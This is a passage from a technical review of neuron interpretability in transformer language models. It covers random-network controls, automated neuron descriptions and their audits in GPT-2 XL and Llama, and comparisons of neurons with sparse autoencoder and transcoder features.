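Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and tested the descriptions on further examples. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

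Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure is already in the text. Any particular word or subject is absent from most sentences, so one can think of an input as a sum of a few components out of a great many. If **z** lists the amounts of these components, nearly all of them zero, and the rows of D are their directions, the input is **x** = **z**D. A random weight matrix W turns it into

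**x**W = **z**(DW)

Although the directions have changed, **z** is the same, so an autoencoder can still find the components. Experiments with small artificial datasets suggested that random layers with a ReLU may even make the data look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

In one control, each token was given a new random vector every time it occurred, so that "weather", for example, no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance. A random network can evidently score well without having learned anything about what the tokens mean, but only if each token keeps the same vector.

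The features themselves did differ, with those from random networks mostly active on one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, but random networks showed no such increase. An untrained network might therefore reproduce the word patterns of the lower layers in the 2021 study, but probably not the shift towards topics. The shift is therefore better evidence of learning than the perfect success rate. The comparison is indirect because Heap and colleagues described features that an autoencoder had learned, not the rows of a random feed-forward layer.

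### Random rows in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to testing random keys. Like a feed-forward layer, a sparse autoencoder begins with a matrix whose rows it compares with the input. In one version, they fixed these rows at random values and trained only the output vectors and the thresholds above which a row becomes active. The inputs came from the residual stream at layer 12 of the trained Gemma-2-2B.

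They sampled 200 units, had a language model describe each from up to 15 top texts, and tested every description on 50 texts that activate the unit, some of them only weakly, and 50 that don't. Guessing would score 0.5. Only about 30% of the random rows scored above 0.7, while the average for a fully trained autoencoder was 0.90. (The paper's headline comparison, 0.87 against 0.90, reflects versions that restrict the output vectors but still let the rows learn.)

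Some random rows have good descriptions, and Korznikov and colleagues found abstract concepts among the best of them. But learned rows do much better in a test that includes weak activations and inactive texts. The BERT annotators saw only the top ten sentences, where random directions look most interpretable. The learned rows come from autoencoders, though, and because transformer training doesn't explicitly reward sparse activations as autoencoder training does, an ordinary key could be anywhere between the random rows and the learned ones in interpretability.

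### Why hidden units might still be special

A defender of the 2021 claim can reply that keys are not arbitrary directions because the layer applies its non-linearity to each hidden unit separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the argument in algebra. Without the non-linearity, a feed-forward layer would compute **x**KᵀV. For any rotation matrix O,

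**x**KᵀV = (**x**KᵀO)(OᵀV)

Each hidden unit in the rotated layer is a mixture of the old ones, but the layer's output is the same. The model's behaviour would then give no reason to prefer the original keys over the mixtures.

With a ReLU, however, training cannot swap keys for mixtures of keys without changing what the layer does. In the toy layer described earlier, the input (1, 1, −2) gives dot products of 2 and −1. The ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the output is (0, 2, 6). Rotating the pair (2, −1) by 45 degrees before the ReLU gives about (2.12, 0.71). Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (2, −1). The second value is now multiplied by −1 instead of 0, and the output becomes (−2, 2, 7).

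*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such hidden units a privileged basis and argues that the non-linearity may encourage meaningful features to line up with them. It says the residual stream has no privileged basis, which is another reason not to treat BERT's coordinates as neurons. But it adds that features often don't line up even with a privileged basis. The algebra shows that individual keys matter to the computation, but it doesn't show that people can recognise what those keys match.

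Training can also favour particular axes where no such non-linearity applies. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared residual-stream coordinates in 12 models with random rotations of them. For each unit in another model, they used some sentences to find the best-matching coordinate and others to measure the correlation. The correlation averaged 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after rotation. This tiny difference favoured the original coordinates in all 12 comparisons. The difference was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. The original coordinates also matched grammatical and word-meaning features slightly better than random rotations did, though much less well than the best rotation the researchers found. An advantage this small would have been too small to detect with the BERT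 study's few dozen lists.

A layer's neurons aren't always its most describable directions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise an OpenAI experiment that searched one layer for directions whose activations a language model could predict from a description. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimised this score, so the gap doesn't show how the neurons would compare with random directions.

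### A control for first-layer rows

The most direct test of the reply would use rotated keys, K′ = OᵀK, where each row of K′ is a random mixture of all the keys in the layer. Because K′ᵀK′ = KᵀK, the rotated rows as a group are exactly as sensitive to every input direction as the originals. They differ from the originals only in that the ReLU never acts on them individually.

Researchers could draw ten rotated rows per layer from the 2021 model, rank the same prefixes by their dot products with these rows, and mix the resulting lists with lists for real keys and lists of random prefixes. Two readers would then look for patterns without knowing which lists were which. They would record how many prefixes the best single pattern covers, since nearly every list will probably have some pattern. At the annotation rate of the 2022 study of values, three sets of 160 lists would take each reader about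 68 hours.

If the rotated rows produced equally coherent lists, the coherence would come from how the model arranges its inputs rather than from the individual keys. If the real keys produced clearly more coherent lists, that would support the 2021 claim in a way the original experiment could not. Repeating the comparison in an untrained copy of the model would then show how much of the advantage comes from training.

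## Machine-written descriptions tested on new text

One person working at 8.5 minutes per list, the rate in the 2022 study of values, would need about 9,300 hours to read the trigger examples of all 65,536 keys in the 2021 model. Language models are much faster, and they also allow a test that the 2021 study lacked. One model describes a neuron from its trigger examples. Another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, then predicts the neuron's activations on other texts from the description alone, and these predictions can be wrong even when the description sounds convincing.

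### From excerpts to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and also made the predictions. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who reran parts of the experiment, describe the steps:

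1. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five excerpts containing the highest activations.
2. GPT-4 read these five excerpts, with the activation next to every token, and wrote a short description of the neuron.
3. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of further excerpts, using only the description.
4. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations.

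The score is the correlation between the two. If *a*ⱼ is the activation on token *j*, *s*ⱼ is the prediction, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages, it equals

Σⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *ā*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) / √(Σⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *ā*)² · Σⱼ(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)²)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means that the predictions are useless. The square of the score is the share of the variation in activations that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.8 means they account for 64% of it, and a score of 0.15 means about 2%.

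Bills and colleagues also tried a causal version, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities changed. This took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people prefer the descriptions with higher scores, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was writing descriptions that it could use but people couldn't understand.

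### Low scores in GPT-2 XL

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as only 0.15. Scores fell with depth, but the 0.147 given earlier for layer 10 was still close to the average. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, reported that over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best were mostly in early layers, where one would expect to find the most neurons tied to particular words. Scores were also lower for larger models, and OpenAI suggested that their later layers might be harder to describe.

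A description may score low because the neuron has no pattern that a short text can capture, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good description. Descriptions written by human contractors were better than GPT-4's but still scored poorly, so GPT-4's failure to spot patterns can't fully explain the low scores.

The results of Lee and colleagues support this. They tried four simpler ways of presenting the excerpts, such as bracketing the most active tokens instead of printing every activation. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the best format raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote them, all five formats, including the original, scored between 0.119 and 0.124. GPT-3.5 made the predictions in both cases, so a better predictor might have raised all the scores.

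Five of the researchers also rated descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original experiment. They looked at each neuron's activations on OpenAI's website and gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the format. Yet descriptions of neurons from the same pool scored only about 0.22 when used to predict activations. Evidently, a description that seems to fit the displayed examples is much easier to write than one that predicts how the neuron responds to other text, and the students in 2021 only had to write the first kind.

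### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that were most likely to be right. They found about 1,700 in the published data with a score of at least 0.8 and tested a random sample of 300.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and write a sentence around each. They then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure selectivity, they searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide which of them fit the description. Any activation above zero counted as active. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

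On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings that fit its description, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fit the description. The first figure measures sensitivity and the second selectivity, which Huang and colleagues call precision and recall. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions are therefore far better than random pairings, but anyone relying on them would often expect activity that doesn't occur and miss activity that does.

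These are some of the published examples:

| Description | Active, as expected | Inactive, although the text fits | Active, although nothing fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "music class every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved for" | "Philadelphia is where the Declaration of Independence" |
| The word "most" and words related to comparison | "a singular event for most people" | "the most talented artist" | "Their hostility towards each other was palpable" |

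The third column contains false positives, where the description predicts an activation that doesn't occur, and the fourth contains false negatives. In the second row, the neuron is active where "most" means "the majority of" and inactive where it forms a superlative, so a more exact description might have separated the two uses.

Huang and colleagues found that the "days of the week" neuron is also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it misses don't follow "on". A phrase such as "on Monday" therefore seems to matter more than the day itself, although the neuron's response to "every Wednesday" shows that "on" isn't required. Nobody could have learned this from five top excerpts that all contain "on" and a weekday.

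Another description was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron was just as active on "drastic", "major" and "enormous". The description covered only one end of the scale. Such cases were a minority. The researchers read 100 descriptions by hand and found at least six that involved opposites. More often, the unexplained texts were unrelated to the description but shared a pattern of their own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons. Many of these neurons therefore need a second description in addition to the first.

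Descriptions of form, such as spelling, had a sensitivity of 78%, compared with 62% for all other descriptions. This fits earlier evidence that shallow patterns are easier to establish than semantic ones.

The 50% figure for selectivity depends on the cut-off of zero, and a higher cut-off would exclude weak activations, which may be less likely to fit the description. Both figures also depend on how GPT-3.5 interprets vague wording. More than 30% of all GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a description such as "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. But vagueness is unlikely to explain why a neuron described as "days of the week" is active on "Facebook".

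Among the 300 descriptions, the original score barely correlated with the F1 score (−0.1). This is partly because all 300 had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, a description that scored 0.95 is no more reliable than one that scored 0.8.

### Why the original score misses these errors

The original score used ten excerpts per neuron, five of them chosen for their high activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Its sensitivity is 50% if the test strings are divided equally between the two years. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the error comes to light only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is

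1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The wrong description would therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

Poor selectivity can go unnoticed in the same way. If a neuron's second pattern occurs in 1% of excerpts and never appears in the top five, there is a 95% chance that none of the random excerpts contains it. Even when weaker activations appear, they barely affect the correlation. Suppose the ten excerpts have 640 tokens, and the neuron's activation is 10 on five tokens that fit the description, 2 on ten tokens that don't, and zero on the rest. A prediction of 10 for the first five tokens and zero everywhere else scores 0.96, although only a third of the tokens that activate the neuron fit its description.

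Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods for this kind of problem by altering correct labels for where a concept is present. In one test they deleted half the labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other they added wrong labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable method should score the altered labels lower. Only five methods passed both tests. Correlation was one of them, but it failed when the sample mixed top and random inputs.

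Bills and colleagues used such a mixture because many neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activation to predict. A high score on the mixture is still better evidence than a list of trigger examples, because the description has to hold for texts that the describer has not seen. But the score mainly measures top-example coherence and provides little evidence of selectivity or sensitivity.

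### Swapping activations to test causal use

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions imply. They used an interchange intervention, the swap illustrated earlier with "The year after 2023 is", which gives a neuron the activation it had on a different input. If the answer doesn't change to match that input, the neuron doesn't determine the answer in that task, though the description may still be accurate about what activates the neuron.

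The year question was only an illustration. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They covered concepts that appear in about 27% of all GPT-2 XL descriptions, not just the 300 in the audit. For each task, the researchers swapped activations in 256 pairs of inputs and counted how often the answer changed as expected. They did this for groups of neurons ranging from 1% of a layer to all of it, and chose the groups in three ways:

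- at random;
- by how strongly the descriptions linked the neurons to the concept;
- by the activations themselves, favouring neurons that are highly active on relevant words and less active on others.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did no better than random ones. Only descriptions about numbers beat chance, and neurons chosen by their activations still did far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching activations accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still 1,280 neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

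These results count against the descriptions more than the neurons. The model clearly uses large groups of neurons, and their activations on relevant words are a good guide to which ones matter. A description based on five excerpts is a poor guide, perhaps because a neuron that helps represent numbers may activate most strongly on something else. The failure of single swaps is also weak evidence against any one description, because many neurons may carry the same information.

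### Descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

A year later, the research organisation Transluce published a much more elaborate version of the method. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated and can have negative activations, so the researchers produced two descriptions of each, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. One neuron activates most positively on references to the east, such as "east coast", and most negatively on references to the Pacific Northwest, which a single list of top examples would have missed.

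For each description, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task wrote 25 candidates, and a second model, trained to predict activations from descriptions, selected the best. Candidates for the same neuron can vary widely in score. Among five candidates for a neuron in layer 31, close to the output, "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron responds to a string of letters, but a reader who noticed only "stable" might well have thought it responded to the word's meaning.

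One of the researchers also described 100 random neurons by hand, and was allowed to revise each description after seeing its score. These are the average scores on held-out texts:

| Description by | Specially trained predictor | Ordinary language model as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce's system | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

All four averages are far above the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, but better describers can account for only a small part of the increase. The human expert's descriptions also scored far above 0.15, and people presumably did not become much better at describing neurons in a year. Training the predictor adds more than 0.2 by itself. The model, the texts and the scoring sample also differed, with the new sample containing 20 top excerpts for every five random ones. The system's lead over the expert is real but small, and the system had 25 attempts per neuron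 while the expert made about three.

The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again, so the GPT-2 XL finding that later layers are harder to describe is not a general rule. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores form two clusters, so these layers seem to contain one group of neurons that are fairly easy to describe and another that are not.

Most of the scoring excerpts are again top examples, which, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, do not represent a neuron's full range of activations. These scores therefore have the same limitation as the earlier ones. When they used the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes, they found "bible" neurons that were active on texts with no biblical content, and some neurons that strongly influenced an answer even though their activations were below the range the descriptions cover. They do not report sensitivity and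 selectivity separately, or scores for an untrained copy of the model, which scored surprisingly close to the trained one in the tests described earlier.

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of describer. *DUNE* (2026) rated the neurons in one layer of a small Gemma 3 model in several ways. The neurons scored 63.4 on one automated test of interpretability but 2.0 on activation prediction. If the 2.0 is a percentage, like the other figures in the table, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.02.

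### Several descriptions for one neuron

Other researchers have given each neuron several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity, and has a language model describe each group. OpenAI had labelled a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it might respond to only one pattern. PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before a noun.

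The paper tests each description on newly written texts that fit it. The measure is the chance that such a text activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Descriptions used for GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

In the random control, the best of five descriptions scores 0.65 by luck alone, so 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, though still clearly better. The average of 0.65 suggests that many of the five descriptions are weak. Every neuron gets five descriptions, so the number of descriptions is not evidence of polysemanticity. The test also measures only sensitivity. It doesn't measure how much of the neuron's activity the five descriptions cover together, which we would need to know to say that five are better than one.

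*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows the number of descriptions per neuron to vary. GPT-4o writes long descriptions from a neuron's top examples and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in a comment". A clustering program groups similar conditions into "modes", and GPT-4o then revises each mode's description up to five times based on its score. This produced about five modes per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between 2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

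Revision raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. The final Llama averages range from 0.39 in layer 10 to 0.52 in layer 20, below Transluce's 0.61. But Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. These neurons may well be among the least selective, so the scores are not comparable with Transluce's. The only numerical comparison they report is between their own method with and without revision, and both versions use the same number of modes. The gain therefore shows that feedback improves descriptions, but the comparison doesn't test whether several descriptions predict activations better than one.

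The modes also overlap, so their number overstates how many distinct patterns a neuron detects. The three modes of a Llama neuron in layer 5 are the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for their institutions, and towns anywhere in the world, which are narrower and broader versions of one pattern. Another neuron's three modes all concern unusual spelling. The program groups descriptions by their wording, not by the texts that activate the neuron, so it can count one pattern described in three ways as three modes.

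In a newer test of their descriptions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 sentences that should strongly activate a neuron and 40 unrelated to the description. They told the model to write literal examples that were certain to work, so the test leaves out borderline cases such as "Thursday" without "on", or "on Facebook". Passing the test shows that a description is roughly right, but not which borderline cases activate the neuron.

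The audit of GPT-2 XL is still the stronger evidence that one description is often not enough, because it started from texts that activate a neuron and found coherent groups among the texts the description didn't cover. Applying the same procedure to a set of modes would show how far above 50% each additional description raises selectivity, and whether sensitivity falls as the descriptions become broader.

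## Repeat studies on newer models and comparison with learned features

Many researchers concluded that a neuron may be the wrong thing to describe if it often needs several descriptions, and they turned to features that a separate network learns from the model. They reasoned that a layer represents more patterns than it has neurons (the superposition described earlier), and that a wider network whose units are rarely active might give each pattern its own unit. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are both used to find such units. A transcoder can also replace a layer's neurons because it imitates the whole layer.

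Learned features are an inexact substitute for neurons. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a published transcoder accounts for 64% of the variation in the layer's output, while the neurons account for all of it by definition. Autoencoders also produce describable features from untrained networks, so an easily described feature may not be one the model uses. Even so, few studies had systematically compared learned features with the neurons they replaced before Ye and colleagues did so in October 2025. Two studies from 2026 went further and examined which neurons the model relies on and which learned features are copies of neurons.

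### Which row of a gated neuron is the detector?

The 2021 model has one first-layer row per neuron. The newer models have two, a gate row **g** and a linear row **u**, and the activation is f(**x**·**g**)(**x**·**u**), so anyone who repeats the 2021 experiment has to decide what to rank the texts by. Ye and colleagues rank them by the product and count a neuron as active when the product is positive. They use the letter K, for key, for the matrix inside the non-linearity, which most others call the gate, and call the other matrix the "gating matrix".

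Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that a strongly active gated neuron does respond to a single direction, but that this direction is neither of its two rows. When **x**·**g** is large and positive, f returns almost the same number, so the activation is close to (**x**·**g**)(**x**·**u**). They derive the direction from the gradient, but a line of algebra leads to the same place:

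(**x**·**g**)(**x**·**u**) = ¼[(**x**·(**g** + **u**))² − (**x**·(**g** − **u**))²]

The product is large and positive when the input matches the sum of the rows, and large and negative when it matches their difference. Here is a toy neuron with **g** = (1, 0) and **u** = (0, 1), and four inputs of the same length:

| Input | **x**·**g** | **x**·**u** | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), along the sum | 2 | 2 | About 4 |
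| (2, −2), along the difference | 2 | −2 | About −4 |
| (2.83, 0), along the gate row | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, −2), opposite to the sum | −2 | −2 | Near 0, because the gate is closed |

The input that matches the gate row perfectly leaves the neuron inactive. Ranking texts only by how well they match the gate row could therefore select texts on which the neuron adds almost nothing to the layer's output.

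Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. They checked the directions on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found a rough match at high activations. The approximation holds only when the gate is open and the two dot products are similar in size, so it does not identify a detector for weak activations. Ye and colleagues collected texts with positive activations, so they looked at only one of each neuron's two sides.

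### Benchmark scores

Ye and colleagues ran the SAEBench tests on neurons as if the feed-forward layer were itself an autoencoder, with the activations as features and the values as their output vectors. They also tried a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons at each token and sets the rest to zero. These are the scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | All neurons | Ten most active | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
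|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| Recognising properties of a text from a few units | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 |
| Splitting one simple concept over several units (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| Removing a misleading association by deleting 20 units | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 |
| Share of output variation accounted for | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

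On the description test, neurons score 0.07 to 0.08 lower than the learned features, but most of that gap disappears when only the ten most active neurons are included. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, with 0.751 for all neurons, 0.807 for the ten most active and 0.817 for an autoencoder. Neurons' strong activations therefore seem about as easy to describe as those of learned features. However, the ten strongest neurons account for only 16% of the variation in Gemma's output. Most of what the layer adds to the residual stream comes from weaker activations, which the ten-neuron version leaves out.

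The third test uses the first letters of words. An autoencoder may have a unit for words that begin with S that fails to activate on some of them, while other units activate instead. This problem is almost absent in neurons, but it is also almost absent in an untrained layer, so the good score is weak evidence in the neurons' favour. Learned features have their clearest advantage in the fourth test, which checks, for example, whether one can remove a classifier's reliance on gender without harming its ability to recognise professions. Ye and colleagues give this test little weight because its scores can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units one deletes.

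Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the second test to 113 tasks, using a single unit per task. Neurons scored higher than learned features in all nine comparisons, which covered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.88 for neurons and 0.84 for transcoder features, where 0.5 is chance. The test measures whether at least one neuron separates two kinds of text, and a later check on two-word phrases shows that this can reveal very little about what the neuron detects.

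### A blind rating of 50 neurons

Ye and colleagues also had a person read the texts, which brings their study closest to a repeat of the 2021 annotation. They drew 50 units at random from each of four sources, all at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and listed the ten texts that most activated each unit in a 200-million-token sample of web text. One of the researchers read the 200 lists in random order without being told the source. The researcher called a unit superficial if it responded to something like a particular word or punctuation mark, conceptual if it responded to a topic or another idea that spans several tokens, and uninterpretable if it showed no clear pattern.

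| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 28% |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 | 36% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 | 30% |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 | 54% |

With 50 neurons, 28% is consistent with a true share between about 17% and 42%. The sample is too small to show a difference between neurons and autoencoder features. The transcoder's lead over neurons is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten of its 13 extra interpretable features are superficial.

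The rating was only partly blind. In a second task, the annotator had to match the same kind of list to its source, and recognised 86% of the plain neurons, against 25% for guessing. Neurons were recognisable by their printed activations, which tend to be small and variable. This could have biased the verdicts on neurons in either direction. But in the version with the ten most active neurons, the annotator matched only 28% correctly, and the pass rate was still only 36%, so recognition can hardly explain why so few neurons passed.

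### From 160 out of 160 to 14 out of 50

The 2021 students found a pattern for every key, and four years later a rater found one for fewer than a third of neurons. The two studies differ in nearly every respect:

| | 2021 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 247 million parameters, one row per neuron | Gemma-2-2B, two rows per neuron |
| Sample | Ten keys from each of 16 layers | 50 neurons from one middle layer |
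| Corpus | The model's own training text, from Wikipedia | Web text |
| List | 25 prefixes from single sentences | Ten texts |
| Requirement | A pattern in at least three prefixes | A clear pattern |
| Patterns per unit | Any number | One overall verdict |
| Reader | One student, who read only lists for real keys | One of the researchers, with four sources mixed |

The requirement and the number of patterns allowed could alone explain much of the gap. Suppose a key has four unrelated patterns, each in five of its 25 prefixes, which is close to the 2021 average. This key would have counted as a success under the 2021 rule. If the patterns are evenly mixed, the top ten prefixes contain two examples of each pattern and two prefixes that fit none, and a reader looking for one clear pattern would probably reject the list. Key 895, with its 21 prefixes ending in "press", would have passed under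 either rule.

Fewer patterns are likely to appear by chance in the shorter list, but its examples are also closer to the neuron's peak activation, where neurons are easiest to interpret, so the list's length matters less than it might seem. In the BERT study, readers found patterns in most lists of only ten sentences, although a pattern there also needed just three examples.

The rater may also have been strict. Only 15 of 50 autoencoder features passed, although people usually consider such features interpretable, and Korznikov and colleagues' descriptions of autoencoder features from the same model were right 90% of the time. The 28% figure for neurons therefore depends heavily on the rater's standard. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is more reliable than either percentage because the same person rated both.

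Depth probably does not explain the difference, because the 2021 students found patterns in all the keys they saw from the middle layers too. A middle layer would have to be much harder to interpret in Gemma than in the older model. The other differences are untested. Wikipedia articles are more uniform than web pages, which may make shared topics more common, and the BERT study found different patterns for the same neuron in different corpora. Gemma-2-2B is also roughly ten times as large as the 2021 model, and its gated neurons may behave differently from ReLU neurons.

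Nobody has rated the same lists under both sets of rules. Ye and colleagues have published their annotation data, so this could be done. One person could apply the 2021 rule to the 50 neuron lists in about seven hours, at the pace of the 2022 study of values. If nearly all of them passed, the disagreement would be mostly about what counts as a pattern. If most still failed, it would have to come from a difference in the model or the corpus.

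### Below the highest activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the human reader with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it ten excerpts for each of two units, plus one more excerpt, and asked which unit the extra one belonged to. When the ten excerpts were the strongest for each unit, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When the excerpts came from ten bands covering each unit's range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons.

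This is direct evidence that a neuron's top examples make it look more coherent than it is. The comparison probably understates the problem, because even the wider sample includes a neuron only on tokens where it is among the most active in its layer. When only the 64 most active neurons count, the average neuron in Gemma 3 4B qualifies on about 0.6% of tokens, whereas the neurons of the 2021 model were active on 10% to 50% of prefixes. The task is also easier than naming a pattern, because a judge can tell a neuron that is mostly active on program code from one that is mostly active on recipes without knowing what in the code activates it.

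The excerpts for one neuron often fall into several groups. For 50 random neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a clustering program sorted up to 4,096 strong activations of each neuron into 16 groups, according to which other neurons were active at the same time. Given examples from two of a neuron's groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned a new example to the right group 93% of the time. The program always makes 16 groups, so that number has no significance. The published results include no groups made from random texts, which a judge might tell apart just as easily. Still, if a neuron responded to a single narrow pattern, its groups should have been hard to distinguish.

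Neuron 5039 in this layer is active on "red", "transparent", "visible", "appear" and "redirect". Some of these words are related in meaning, while "red" and "redirect" share only their first letters. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active together with one that responds to colours and one that responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy". Each of the three also responds to other words, but their combination is specific to "red", much as three neurons in a Pythia model jointly identified "social security".

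A transcoder trained on the layer learned a feature that is active only on "red". Its output vector is closer to a weighted sum of four neurons' values (cosine 0.78) than to the value of neuron 5039 alone (0.58). Here the learned feature separates something that the neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski present this as a single case and are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

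### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many other transcoder features turn out to be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each feature's input direction with the sum and difference of each neuron's two rows, and its output vector with each neuron's value. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input direction and output vector both match the same neuron with a cosine above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. In the 13 published transcoders they studied, these features typically form a cluster well apart from the rest.

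Neuron features are a minority of the features in a transcoder, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. With a threshold of 0.6, they account for between 38% and 83% of all feature activations two thirds of the way up the models, and for more than half in most of the transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, their share rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over 50% in the middle layers.

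The contrast between early and late layers is less clear across all 13 transcoders. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, averaged over each half of the model, neuron features make up 10% to 46% of activations in the lower half and 14% to 59% in the upper half. The upper half has the larger share in 11 transcoders, but its share exceeds 50% in only seven. A general rise with depth fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers spread word combinations over many neurons, though the early-layer figures also depend on how the transcoder was trained.

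In a 2025 study, Ye and colleagues found much less overlap than Shabalin and Piotrowski did. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, only 5.7% of neurons had a value with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any transcoder feature's output vector, and 41% had no match above 0.3. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a match above 0.9 for 56% of neurons with a transcoder of 32,000 features, and for 86% with one of 256,000. They studied a later layer, used wider transcoders, and also counted matches with the opposite of a value. Ye and colleagues' transcoder has fewer than two features per neuron, too few to have one for each neuron's value and another for its opposite.

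In the 2025 study, another of the researchers could interpret 23 of 50 neurons with a close match in the transcoder, but only nine of 50 without one. Neurons with a close match therefore seem easier to interpret, at least in that layer.

The transcoder could have learned any directions but often learned those of individual neurons, so these directions, including the first-layer rows, are good units for imitating the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how the output changes when the input changes slightly. On this measure, neuron features alone resembled the real layer as closely as the whole transcoder did (about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match), while all other features together reached about 0.05. The other features may still capture patterns in the text, but they do little to reproduce this aspect of the layer.

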